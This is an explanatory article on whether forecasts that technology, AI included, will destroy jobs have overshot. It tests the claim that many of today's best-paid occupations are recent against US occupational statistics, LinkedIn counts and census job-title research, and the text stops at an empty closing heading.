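# New high-paying occupations and the record of forecasts that technology will destroy jobs

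## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines or software take over work that people did. The public has worried about it for centuries, and economists have long dismissed the worry. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute, which now covers office and professional work as well as factory work.

A common reply to forecasts of job loss points to jobs that did not exist a generation ago. George (2026) pointed out in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* that in 2000 it was easy to see that travel agents were in trouble and much harder to imagine an industry built on moving companies' computing to the cloud. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs made the same case more soberly in a report summarised in eWeek's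 *Goldman Sachs: AI's Job Hit Will Be Brief as Productivity Rises*. They cited the "poor track record" of past predictions and an estimate that about 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

The argument has three steps:

1. Many of today's well-paid occupations are recent.
2. People who forecast job losses count the jobs that will go and miss the jobs that will come.
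3. Their forecasts, including those about AI, are therefore too high.

Each step can be true or false independently of the others. Well-paid new occupations may exist but employ too few people to make up for losses elsewhere. A forecaster may leave out new jobs on purpose because the question was how many existing jobs machines would remove, in which case the new jobs do not show that the forecast was too high. Forecasts can also be too high for reasons unrelated to new occupations, such as firms buying the machines more slowly than expected. Even a long run of excessive forecasts about earlier machines would not show that AI resembles those machines. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and other countries may differ.

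### Tasks, job titles and occupations

A nurse on a coronary care unit reads heart monitors, gives drugs, writes up notes and talks to families. Each of these is a task, a single piece of work within her job. Her job title, the name that she or her employer gives the job, might be "coronary care unit staff nurse". Her occupation in official statistics is registered nurse. An occupation is a category that groups many jobs whose holders share certain defining tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* includes her job title among its examples. It is a guide to the list that US federal agencies must use when they publish figures on occupations. There are tens of thousands of job titles, but the list has only 867 detailed occupations.

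Job titles multiply faster than occupations because an employer can create a title at any time. A new occupation enters the list only if its work differs enough from that of existing occupations and either the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect good enough survey data to publish figures on it. There is no minimum size, and a small occupation concentrated in one industry or region may qualify when a larger one scattered across the economy does not. Workers whose occupation is not listed separately are counted in a residual category with "All Other" in its name. The current list dates from 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to start using the next one in 2028, so an occupation that arose in 2020 may not appear in official figures for most of a decade.

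Someone who says that a job did not exist fifteen years ago may therefore mean either the title or the occupation. The claim is much easier to support for titles, because an employer can create a new title without creating new work, as when a hospital renames its coronary care nurses.

Machines usually take over tasks, and a job disappears only when enough of its tasks have gone. If a hospital buys software that writes up a registered nurse's notes, she loses a task to a machine, which economists call displacement. If the hospital also starts sending patients home with wearable heart monitors and asks her to follow up the alerts, she gains a new one. This is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Occupational statistics record neither change, because she is still a registered nurse.

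*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses displacement and reinstatement to explain employment growth in US industries. Displacement on its own shifts work away from people, reinstatement shifts it back, and rising productivity increases demand for labour generally. Employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before the study, and the paper attributes the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks kept arriving, but not at a constant rate, and the theory does not require that rate to match the rate of displacement.

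### Gross loss, net loss and harm to workers

If machines remove 20 of a town's 100 jobs over ten years and employers create 15 others, the gross loss is 20 jobs and the net loss is 5. A forecaster who predicted a gross loss of 20 would be right. A critic who saw that the town had only 5 fewer jobs and called the forecast four times too high would be comparing a forecast of gross loss with the actual net loss.

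Gross job gains and losses in the US are each far larger than the net change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private workplaces that opened or grew between December 2025 and March 2026 added 7.38 million jobs, while those that closed or shrank cut 7.29 million, for a net gain of 88,000. The losses include every cause, from bankruptcies to lost contracts. The figures understate turnover because the Bureau compares each workplace's total headcount at the two dates, so an office that dismisses ten typists and hires ten programmers in the same quarter shows no change.

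Flows of this size give a scale for judging forecasts of gross job loss. Goldman Sachs has estimated that AI could displace roughly 15 million American workers over a decade, or 1.5 million a year. The Miami Herald noted in 2026 that the economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs has argued that a 5 percent increase in job creation would absorb everyone AI displaced. His arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish whether that increase will happen. If job destruction rose 5 percent instead and creation stayed the same, an annual gain of a million jobs would become a loss of nearly half a million.

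Net figures don't show what happens to individual workers. If employers in the town created 20 jobs instead of 15, the net loss would be zero. But if the new jobs went to school-leavers and newcomers, the 20 people who lost their work might be no better off than if employers had created only 15.

Something close to this happened in American manufacturing areas after imports from China surged in the 2000s. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed both the areas and their workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the hard-hit areas more than regained the jobs they had lost. The workers, on average, did not recover. Those who had started in manufacturing were more likely to drop out of employment or take lower-paid work in other sectors. By tracing the flows of individual workers, the study found that nearly all of the rebound came from young adults and foreign-born immigrants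 taking their first US jobs, many of them in low-wage services. The study shows that a place can recover its jobs even if the people who lost them do not recover, but the size of the damage does not carry over to technology because the cause here was trade.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, reports more direct evidence on technology from Goldman Sachs economists, who tracked more than 20,000 Americans from two generations. After workers lost a job in an occupation that technology was shrinking, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next ten years than those of people who had never lost a job. The gap with people who had lost jobs for other reasons was 5 points. This smaller gap is the better measure of what technology adds, because losing any job tends to lower earnings. Younger, college-educated and urban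 workers lost about half as much as the rest.

Part of the explanation is that new jobs often require new skills, even within the same occupation. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) measures changing skill requirements in online vacancies and attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the newly required skills moved to occupations where their old skills were still useful but paid less. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, finds that technologies that complement labour are associated with higher employment in an occupation but weaker earnings growth for the people already in it, mainly older and highly paid workers.

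*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, which uses Swedish records, estimates a smaller average loss. Workers who started out in an occupation that later declined lost an average of 2 to 5 percent of their cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, though the lowest earners in those occupations lost considerably more. The average includes people who kept their jobs or left in good time, which is probably one reason it is small.

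The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million people in the United States who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years. The Bureau calls them displaced whether their workplace closed, there was too little work or their position was abolished, so the term covers much more than jobs lost to machines. By January 2026, 66 percent were working again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

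### The lump-of-labour fallacy

George's essay describes alarm about AI as the "lump-of-labor" fallacy "with updated branding". The fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does is lost to people. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891. Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID* recounts that his article was about why working men disliked piece-work, and it had little to do with machines. Schloss attributed to these men the idea that a man who produces as much as he can takes work from the unemployed.

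The standard answer is that the amount of work is not fixed. When a machine makes a product cheaper, buyers spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. The people accused of the lump of labor fallacy may not actually believe that the amount of work is fixed. Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, questioned the authenticity of the charge and found that economists' explanations of the fallacy contradict one another.

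Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, raise a further difficulty that matters more for AI. They accept that the amount of work is not fixed, but deny that this guarantees demand for labour. Demand for labour rises in proportion to productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant. It roughly did for much of the twentieth century, but since the early 2000s the US share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its former level.

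Their explanation is based on tasks. If a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, employers will use the machine, however much of that task there is to do. In the extreme case, machines take over more and more tasks and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This argument does not assume a fixed amount of work. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to farm horses. There was still plenty of ploughing to do after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped using horses for it. Autor and his co-authors do not predict this outcome for people. Human work has become more varied over the decades, which they attribute to new tasks that call for new expertise. But that only describes how fast such tasks have appeared so far, and it has to be checked again for each technology.

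George grants in a footnote that demand for some goods has a ceiling, since few households want a third car, but he finds it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking has reached one. He may well be right, but unlimited demand for thinking would support human employment only to the extent that employers kept paying people to do it, and his reasoning leaves open whether they would.

### How to judge a forecast

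To score a forecast, we need to know what quantity the forecaster predicted, by what date, and whether the claim was about technical possibility, gross job loss or net job loss.

The last of these causes the most confusion. Suppose three people had made forecasts about the first version of the 100-job town, which lost 20 jobs and gained 15. One said that machines would be able to do 40 of the jobs, another that machines would remove 20, and the third that the town would end up with 5 fewer jobs. All three could be right, although a newspaper might report their numbers as rival estimates of "jobs lost". Each forecast has to be checked with different evidence. The first is about technical possibility, as are the claims behind measures of a job's exposure to AI, and checking it requires testing the machines. Checking the second, a forecast of gross loss, requires following the original jobs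 to see which survived. Total employment at the end of the period is direct evidence only for checking the third, a forecast of net loss.

Checking a forecast also requires knowing which quantity it was about, because the number of jobs, the number of workers, the hours they work and the share of the population in work can all move differently. John Maynard Keynes's prediction of a 15-hour week, which George cites as a famous failure, was about hours, so a count of jobs can't show whether it was right. In the areas that Chinese imports hit, the number of jobs recovered while the share of residents in work stayed low, so a forecaster could have been right about one and wrong about the other.

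A forecast must have a date before anyone can show that it was wrong. Goldman Sachs's figure of 15 million is for the mid-2030s, so low unemployment in 2026 would not count against it. George attacks the prospect of "economy-wide, permanent unemployment", but his account gives no date for it, so no one could declare it wrong in any particular year. For the three-step argument, a forecast overshoots when it predicts more job loss by its stated date than occurred, with both measured in the same quantity.

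Most forecasts also depend on conditions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains that forecasts for AI differ because they depend on how fast AI improves and spreads, what it costs, how well it substitutes for people, and how readily firms and workers adapt. A forecaster may correctly predict what a machine will be able to do but overestimate how quickly employers will adopt it. The forecast will then overstate the number of jobs lost by a given date, though those jobs may still disappear later.

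## The claim that many top-paid jobs are less than fifteen years old

The first of the argument's three steps is the claim that many of today's well-paid occupations are recent. Versions of this claim count different things over different periods, from the past decade to the years since 1940, and most come from organisations with a commercial reason to be optimistic about work. None of these organisations measured how many of the best-paid jobs are less than fifteen years old, and it seems no study has. Official US data allow a rough test.

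### Versions of the claim

The version closest to the fifteen-year wording is in the Pew Research Center's 2014 *Reshaping the workplace*. Pew compared the occupations in the US government's 1999 and 2013 wage surveys. It named seven that were only in the later one: computer network support specialists, computer network architects, information security analysts, web developers, logisticians, solar panel installers and wind turbine technicians. About 625,000 people worked in these occupations, less than half of one percent of American jobs, and Pew made no claim about their pay.

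Pew was careful to say that these jobs did not exist "officially, at least". The older survey had probably counted some of the same people as computer programmers or under another broad heading. Solar installers also had other codes before they got their own, according to the government's notice in the Federal Register (2009). Pew is a non-partisan research centre with no commercial interest in the claim, though it published the comparison to accompany its own survey of experts on AI and jobs.

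The most quoted version of the claim comes from LinkedIn. NDTV's *10% Of Workers Hired This Year Hold Job Titles* (2024) reported LinkedIn's estimate that 10 percent of workers hired around the world that year had job titles that did not exist in 2000, such as sustainability manager, social media manager and customer success manager. A few months later, the World Economic Forum's *AI is shifting the workplace skillset. But human skills still count* (2025) repeated the estimate and put the US share closer to 20 percent. By December 2025, the Wall Street Journal was crediting LinkedIn with an estimate that one in five Americans has a job that did not exist in 2000. Newser's *20% of Today's Jobs Didn't Exist in 2000* (2025) applied that figure to all of today's jobs in its headline.

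People repeating the claim applied a figure for new hires to all workers. That probably overstates the share of workers with new titles, because these titles are most common in growing fields that do a lot of hiring. If people with new titles changed jobs twice as often as everyone else, a fifth of hires would correspond to only about 11 percent of workers. The claim also treats new job titles as new jobs, but a customer success manager, who tries to keep a software company's clients from cancelling, does much of what an account manager did in 2000. LinkedIn opened in 2003, so for earlier titles it has to rely on outside lists or on what its members later wrote about their careers.

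LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) reports that AI created 1.3 million jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025 and describes them as "highly skilled". But 774,000 of them, or 59 percent, are for data annotators, who label text and images or grade answers so that AI systems can learn from them. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) puts annotators' median pay at $51,000, almost exactly the median for all American jobs. The other four job titles in LinkedIn's count, which include AI engineer and head of AI, account for about 533,000 jobs.

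LinkedIn's claim that these roles did not exist five years ago is doubtful for at least two of them. Researchers were paying people online to label images well before 2021. Palantir, a data-analysis company, popularised the job of forward-deployed engineer in the 2010s, according to The Next Web's *The seven new job titles that AI created*. These engineers work inside a customer's business to fit the software to it. LinkedIn also does not explain how it distinguished new jobs from existing ones with new titles.

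LinkedIn sells recruitment and training services, and its report recommends them to employers by name. Its chief operating officer, Shapero, wrote an article for the World Economic Forum's website, *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, that presented the count as a corrective to "popular narratives" about AI. Other people have since attributed the number to the Forum, so readers may mistake it for a second, separate count.

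*Pursuing a 6-figure income?* (Mattson, 2026) reports on a list of 15 six-figure jobs that did not exist a decade ago, from Ladders, a job-search site for people who earn more than $100,000 a year. Marc Cenedella, the chief executive of Ladders, told Mattson that more than 1.3 million jobs had appeared since AI became a household term, many of them paying 56 percent more than the rest. The 1.3 million matches LinkedIn's count, and if it comes from there, most of those jobs are data annotation and pay about half of Ladders' $100,000 threshold. The list is also drawn from people who already earn six figures, so it can show that well-paid recent titles exist but not how common they are. Quartz's *12 jobs that didn't even exist 20 years ago* has a similar list, which draws on a company that helps people write CVs.

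Bank of America's version of the claim covers the longest period. *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a report in which the bank's economists, like those at Goldman Sachs, cited the estimate that 60 percent of US jobs did not exist in 1940. They added that data scientist, social media manager and cloud developer had gone from almost unknown to "mainstream" within 20 years. The 60 percent figure comes from research on job titles in the US census and covers more than eight decades, so it is weak evidence about the last fifteen years. The bank is also a large employer that uses AI, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has publicly argued that AI will augment its staff.

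### The best-paid occupations

Jobs less than fifteen years old in 2026 appeared after 2011, so the list to compare with is the 2010 US occupational classification, which the government replaced in 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a crosswalk, a table that matches each 2010 occupation with its successor or successors. The bureau's *Explanatory note on the crosswalk from the 2010 SOC* (2017) gives examples of splits and mergers. Public relations and fundraising managers became two occupations, while librarians and audio-visual collections specialists became one. A fundraising manager therefore has a code that did not exist in 2010, although she may have been doing the same work for decades.

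The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports pay in about 830 occupations in May 2025. In 24 of them, the median was above $200,000 a year. The table converts the bureau's hourly medians to annual pay by multiplying them by 2,080 hours. The top ten match those in WageDex's *Top 10 Highest-Paying US Occupations by National Median Wage*, which compiles the same data. The figure for airline pilots comes from WageDex.

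| Occupation | Median annual pay | Own code in 2010? |
|---|---|---|
| Pediatric surgeons | $559,000 | No |
| Cardiologists | $496,000 | No |
| Radiologists | $421,000 | No |
| Surgeons, all other | $414,000 | No (remainder after a split) |
| Anesthesiologists | $391,000 | Yes |
| Orthopedic surgeons, except pediatric | $359,000 | No |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | $352,000 | Yes |
| Emergency medicine physicians | $336,000 | No |
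| Dermatologists | $329,000 | No |
| Pathologists | $312,000 | No |
| Prosthodontists | $311,000 | Yes |
| Ophthalmologists, except pediatric | $300,000 | No |
| Obstetricians and gynecologists | $293,000 | Yes |
| Orthodontists | $289,000 | Yes |
| Psychiatrists | $282,000 | Yes |
| Physicians, all other | $266,000 | No (remainder after a split) |
| General internal medicine physicians | $257,000 | Yes, under another name |
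| Neurologists | $249,000 | No |
| Family medicine physicians | $244,000 | Yes, under another name |
| Nurse anesthetists | $237,000 | Yes |
| Airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers | $232,000 | Yes |
| Dentists, all other specialists | $225,000 | Yes |
| Chief executives | $214,000 | Yes |
| Pediatricians, general | $210,000 | Yes |

Eleven of the 24 had no code of their own in 2010, but that does not make them new jobs. Nine are long-established medical specialties, and the other two are what remained of broader categories after the specialties were given separate codes. In 2010 cardiologists were counted under "physicians and surgeons, all other". The 2018 revision gave cardiologists, dermatologists and emergency physicians their own codes, according to a conversion table from WisConomy (2021), Wisconsin's labour-market data service. Emergency medicine, the youngest of the nine,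 became a recognised American specialty in 1979.

So none of the 24 occupations consists of work that began in the last fifteen years. Computer and information systems managers, physicists and general dentists, slightly further down the list, aren't new either, since all three had codes in 2010.

Official figures can make top-paid jobs look newer than they are, because some long-established occupations are new only to the data. HRMorning's *BLS changes occupation definitions* reported that cardiologists were the best paid of the occupations new to the bureau's data, at an average of $353,970, with emergency physicians, orthopedic surgeons and dermatologists also above $300,000. The larger newly listed occupations included tutors, emergency medical technicians, and shuttle drivers and chauffeurs.

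The bureau's wage survey leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms and many bonuses, as well as pay in shares, according to WageDex. If someone who trains AI models receives a good salary and a much larger grant of shares, the survey would count only the salary, and might classify that person as a software developer or a computer and information research scientist. The median for research scientists, about $140,000, doesn't show how many people with newer titles earn several times that. The ranking shows that no recent occupation is among the best paid, but it doesn't rule out recent job titles that pay as much as surgery.

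### Data scientists and other recent occupations

Data scientist is the usual example of a well-paid new job and appears in the versions of the claim from LinkedIn, Quartz and Bank of America. The title is slightly too old for the fifteen-year claim. The National Science Board, which advises the US government, used the term in 2005 for people who manage collections of research data. DJ Patil and Jeff Hammerbacher usually get credit for making it a job title in 2008, when they ran data teams at LinkedIn and Facebook.

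Data scientists got an official code ten years later, in the 2018 classification. The Office of Management and Budget (2017) defined them as people who turn raw data into useful information with programming, data mining and machine learning. The new occupation absorbed some older ones. O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, places business intelligence analysts and clinical data managers under it. The government had previously counted the analysts among miscellaneous computer occupations and the data managers among statisticians.

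In May 2025 the United States had 262,440 data scientists, with median pay of about $120,000 a year. They outnumbered statisticians, the closest older occupation, nine to one and earned about 14 percent more at the median. But calling the occupation "mainstream" is a stretch, since it accounts for only about one American job in 590.

It is harder to say how much of the work is new. Companies were analysing customer records long before 2008, and some data scientists would have been called statisticians or analysts a generation ago. Others build systems that learn from millions of records a day, which few analysts did in 2000. The official figures put them all under one code, so they don't separate people doing new work from those who only have a new title.

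Information security analysts, who protect computer networks, earn slightly more, with a median of about $129,000, and there were 190,650 of them in May 2025. They miss the fifteen-year cut-off because they already had their own code in the 2010 classification, according to code tables from Chmura, a labour-market data company. Web developers also got a code in 2010, nearly twenty years after the first websites. Pew found 112,820 web developers in 2013, but there were only 70,190 in May 2025, with median pay of about $93,000. The occupation seems to have shrunk because the 2018 revision gave web and digital interface designers a separate code. There are now 113,330 of these designers, with median pay of $104,000.

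Lowering the threshold from $200,000 to $100,000 a year gives 20 occupations that had no code of their own in 2010, excluding the "all other" categories. They contain about 2.2 million jobs, or 1.4 percent of the 155.5 million in the survey. Nearly half of those jobs are held by project management specialists, whom the government used to count among miscellaneous business specialists, and employers were hiring project managers long before 2018. Facilities managers, public relations managers, fundraising managers, clinical and counseling psychologists and the nine medical specialties also do long-established work under new codes. Financial risk specialists and medical dosimetrists, who plan radiation treatment, are small occupations.

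That leaves four computing occupations that are more plausibly recent: data scientists, software testers, web and digital interface designers, and database architects. Together they have about 630,000 jobs, 0.4 percent of the total. Database architects are the best paid, at about $139,500. Adding information security analysts and computer network architects, whose codes date from 2010, would bring the count to one million jobs, or 0.6 percent. Even these figures overstate how much of the work is new, because companies employed people to test software and design databases well before 2010.

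I have left out the 1.69 million software developers. Their code is also new, but the 2018 revision created it by merging two older groups of developers. Including them would nearly double the count of well-paid jobs with new codes without adding anyone whose work is new.

### Work too new to have a code

Official lists also cause the opposite error by missing new work. The government began planning the 2018 classification in early 2012, invited public comments in 2014 and settled the final list in November 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC System*. For about two years after that, the bureau published figures for combinations of old and new codes while its surveys moved to the new codes. Its first separate figures for data scientists were for May 2021, thirteen years after Patil and Hammerbacher adopted the title.

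The first round of public comments on the 2028 list of occupations closed in August 2024, when many current AI job titles were rare or did not exist. But the timetable in the bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* includes a second round. If the changeover to the new list takes as long as the last one, an occupation that arose in 2023 may not have separate figures until about 2032.

Until then, people doing such work appear in the data under other occupations. Statisticians classify workers by what they do, so they assign someone with an unfamiliar title to the existing occupation with the closest tasks. George's example of an industry that nobody foresaw in 2000 is cloud computing. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, but twenty years later "cloud architect" still has no code of its own, so the official figures include cloud architects without showing how many there are.

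Researchers have tried to get around this by using job advertisements and CVs. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to pick out advertisements for jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems. It then used employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States had such jobs in March 2026. That is equivalent to a third of one percent of the jobs in the wage survey, and it includes people whom the government already counts as data scientists or software developers.

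Nordfors (2026), in *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, asked whether these people form an occupation. He analysed 8.2 million American CVs written between August 2022 and January 2026. He defined an occupation as a group of people who share a professional vocabulary and also resemble one another in the rest of their CVs. To identify shared vocabulary, he looked for terms that appear in the same CVs more often than they would if shuffled at random. He ran a similar test on the people, then removed the shared terms to see whether the people still resembled one another.

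The method correctly identified two established occupations. For AI, it found that a distinct vocabulary had formed in early 2024 but that the people using it had not become a distinct group. They had added AI tools to the careers they already had. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations and has not yet become a separate occupation.

This is useful evidence against treating every new AI title as a new occupation, though the method is new and Nordfors calls it an early attempt. His employer, BOLD, runs websites that help people write CVs, so the data cover people who were looking for work and may miss specialists whom companies recruit directly. And if AI is changing the tasks within existing occupations, there could be a lot of new work without any new occupations.

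Some of the new titles may also disappear before anyone can classify them. The prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, rose and fell between two revisions of the official list. In 2023 the technology industry was promoting it as a job that could pay $200,000 and required no coding. Two years later, Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, reported that the title was already obsolete because better models had turned prompt writing into a skill that many workers needed.

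Other job titles are in demand for now. The Next Web found starting salaries for forward-deployed engineers from $115,000 to more than $200,000, and about 19 times as many advertisements for them in January 2026 as a year earlier. It also listed an "evangelist" post at the AI company Anthropic that paid $240,000, and estimates of $265,000 to $494,000 for chief AI officers in private companies.

Several of these are familiar jobs with a new emphasis. An evangelist promotes a company's products to outside developers, work that software firms were hiring people to do in the 1980s. One of the "vibe coder" jobs on the list, at TikTok with pay starting at $108,000, is a product design job for someone who can build prototypes with AI tools. At the bottom of the range, gig workers who train AI models earn between $15 and roughly $200 an hour.

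### Which versions are true

The claim is true of job titles, though it is easy to satisfy. Employers now advertise a fair number of jobs paying more than $100,000 a year under titles that hardly anyone used in 2011. But nobody has counted how many of the best-paid titles are that recent, and the available lists come from companies that chose the examples.

The claim is false when jobs are classified by occupation, since almost all the highest-paid occupations are in medicine and dentistry. Some recent occupations do pay well, namely data scientists and a few others in computing, most of which have median pay between $100,000 and $140,000. Even for these, it is safer to say that the official occupation code is recent than that the work is.

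Well-paid recent occupations employ a very small share of American workers. The four computing occupations make up 0.4 percent of jobs. Adding all of CSET's AI developers, assuming none are already counted in those four, would raise the share to about 0.7 percent. The true share could be higher, because official lists lag behind new work and neither count includes well-paid new work outside computing, but it would have to be many times higher for "many" to be a fair description.

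This weakens the first step of the argument less than it might seem. New jobs do not have to be well paid to replace lost ones, and a data annotator counts towards employment as much as an AI engineer does. To measure how much employment new kinds of work provide at every pay level, we need records of job titles that go back further and are much more detailed than a list of 830 occupations.

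## New job titles in the US census since 1940

The US Census Bureau has detailed records of job titles because it asks people to describe their work in their own words. Its coders sort the answers using an index of about 35,000 titles, each assigned to an occupation. The Bureau updates the index roughly every ten years, and a title that first appears in a new edition suggests that a new kind of job has become common. Economists call employment in such titles "new work", and their estimates of it are the source of the claim that 60 percent of American jobs did not exist in 1940.

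### How a title enters the index

When census coders repeatedly find a job description that fits no title in the index, they refer it to managers, who decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traces these additions from 1940 to 2018. They include mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010). Many have little to do with technology, such as tattooer (1950), hypnotherapist (1980) and drama therapist (2018).

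The date a title entered the index shows when the job became common, which may be long after someone first did it. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the 1910 census that they were aeroplane inventors, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. The lag is usually shorter. The researchers searched digitised books and found that the typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use peaked or the decade before.

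The Bureau does not mark which titles are new, so the researchers compared successive editions, first with software and then by hand. They discarded rewordings such as "software applications developer", because "software developer" was already listed. A title counted as new only if it added a specialism, a tool or method, or an educational requirement.

The Census Bureau rarely removes old titles, so the index records new kinds of work but not the disappearance of old ones. Any amount of old work could therefore have been lost, even if a large amount of new work appeared.

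### Lin's method and the 60 percent figure

The index lists titles but not how many people hold them, and the public census files give only each worker's occupation. Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009; published in a journal in 2011) therefore assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles in their occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers are counted as doing new work. Lin used these estimates to compare cities and found more new work in places that started out with many graduates and a wide variety of industries.

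Workers are not spread evenly across job titles. "Pediatric orthodontist" counts for as much as "dentist" under this method, though far fewer people hold the title. Autor and colleagues checked the method against the 1940 census, whose original answers are now public. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than proportionally.

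They nevertheless used the method for their main estimate. For each of 12 broad groups of occupations, they divided the number of titles added to the index after 1940 by the total number in the 2018 edition, then applied that share to the group's employment. By this estimate, roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* gives about 85 percent for health services, which covers aides but not doctors and nurses.

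Autor told MIT News that about six in ten of today's jobs "didn't exist in 1940", and banks have repeated the claim in similar words. The method supports only the weaker claim that the titles of these jobs were not in the 1940 index. Some of the jobs existed in 1940 but were rare.

### From the middle of the pay scale to both ends

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work. Clerical and production occupations in the middle of the pay scale added many job titles, and employment grew quickly among typists, secretaries, mechanics and machine operators.

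After 1980 far fewer new titles appeared in production, clerical work, construction and transport. Among workers with college degrees, the whole shift was towards professional occupations. Among those without, most of it was towards low-paid personal and health services, with a smaller increase in professional work. New work for people without degrees therefore became less likely to pay a middling wage.

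Occupations that gained new titles could also decline later. Typists, secretaries and stenographers gained jobs and titles quickly before 1980, but afterwards they gained few titles and their share of employment fell.

### Which inventions create new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of displacement and reinstatement does not identify which inventions take tasks away from people and which create new tasks. Autor and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of invention by using software to compare the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation.

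One description, taken from a government handbook called the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, covered the tasks that workers did. A patent that resembles those tasks is probably for something that could do them in place of the workers. The researchers called such patents automation patents. For example, a 1976 patent for an "automatic mail processing apparatus" matches the occupation of mail handler.

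The other description was the occupation's list of job titles in the census index, which the researchers treated as a guide to what the occupation produces. Patents that resemble these titles, called augmentation patents, may improve the product or extend its uses, and so create work for people. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matches the occupation that includes fingernail technicians. The researchers kept the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

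The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another. For example, a system for handling healthcare paperwork augments the work of computer scientists and automates the work of health record technicians. Occupations with many augmenting patents also tend to have many automating ones, which makes the effects of the two kinds hard to separate.

An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained about 2 percent more new titles over a decade than similar occupations did. Automation patents had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for augmentation. In the paper's abstract, they make the stronger claim that automation slows new work. Some estimates for the years after 1980 point that way, but they become too imprecise to support the claim when only similar occupations are compared.

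A new title in the index could itself produce matches with patents, which would make the result circular. The researchers removed the new titles before matching and got similar results.

### Evidence about cause

These comparisons do not establish that inventions cause new work. If people start spending more on health care, inventors may file more medical patents and hospitals may create more specialised jobs, without either causing the other.

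To deal with this, the researchers looked for inventions whose timing had nothing to do with current demand. They used breakthrough patents, which resemble few patents from the previous five years but many from the next ten. A breakthrough tends to produce a wave of further patents in its field about twenty years later, and the field was not patenting unusually fast before the breakthrough. The researchers counted the breakthroughs matched to each occupation, used them to predict its patents two decades later, and tested whether new titles followed the predicted patenting.

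Augmentation patents had an effect on new job titles of about the same size as in the simple comparison. Automation patents again had no clear effect. The method assumes that a breakthrough affects an occupation two decades later only through the patents that follow it. That may not be entirely true of computing, which also changed how offices were organised in ways that nobody patented. The evidence is also weaker for 1940 to 1980, when breakthroughs predicted later patents less well.

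Demand for an occupation's products matters too. Between 1990 and 2018, occupations in industries that faced more competition from Chinese imports gained fewer new titles than similar occupations elsewhere. They had not been falling behind in the previous two decades, so the imports are a plausible cause. An ageing population led to more new titles in the occupations that serve it. Changes in the age structure help explain new titles among practical nurses, waiters and housekeepers, occupations that few augmentation patents match.

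### Effects on employment

New titles matter to the wider argument only if they come with jobs. Using the same breakthroughs, Autor and colleagues estimated that 10 percent more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.36 percent over a decade, while 10 percent more automation patents lowered it by about 0.42 percent.

The balance seems to have worsened since 1980. The gain from 10 percent more augmentation patents fell from 0.52 percent per decade in 1940–1980 to 0.28 percent in 1980–2018. The loss from 10 percent more automation patents rose from 0.28 percent, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, to 0.51 percent. These changes could be due to chance, because the earlier estimates have wide margins of error. Simple comparisons that do not use breakthroughs show the same pattern more clearly, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Autor and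 colleagues wrote in a summary of the paper that automation "may be pulling ahead", and called the finding tentative.

All these estimates compare occupations within the same industry. They show that automated occupations shrank relative to others, but not whether total employment rose or fell, because an invention that cuts jobs in one occupation may lower prices and raise employment in another. The results are therefore consistent with forecasts of either a net gain or a net loss of jobs.

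### Counting workers directly

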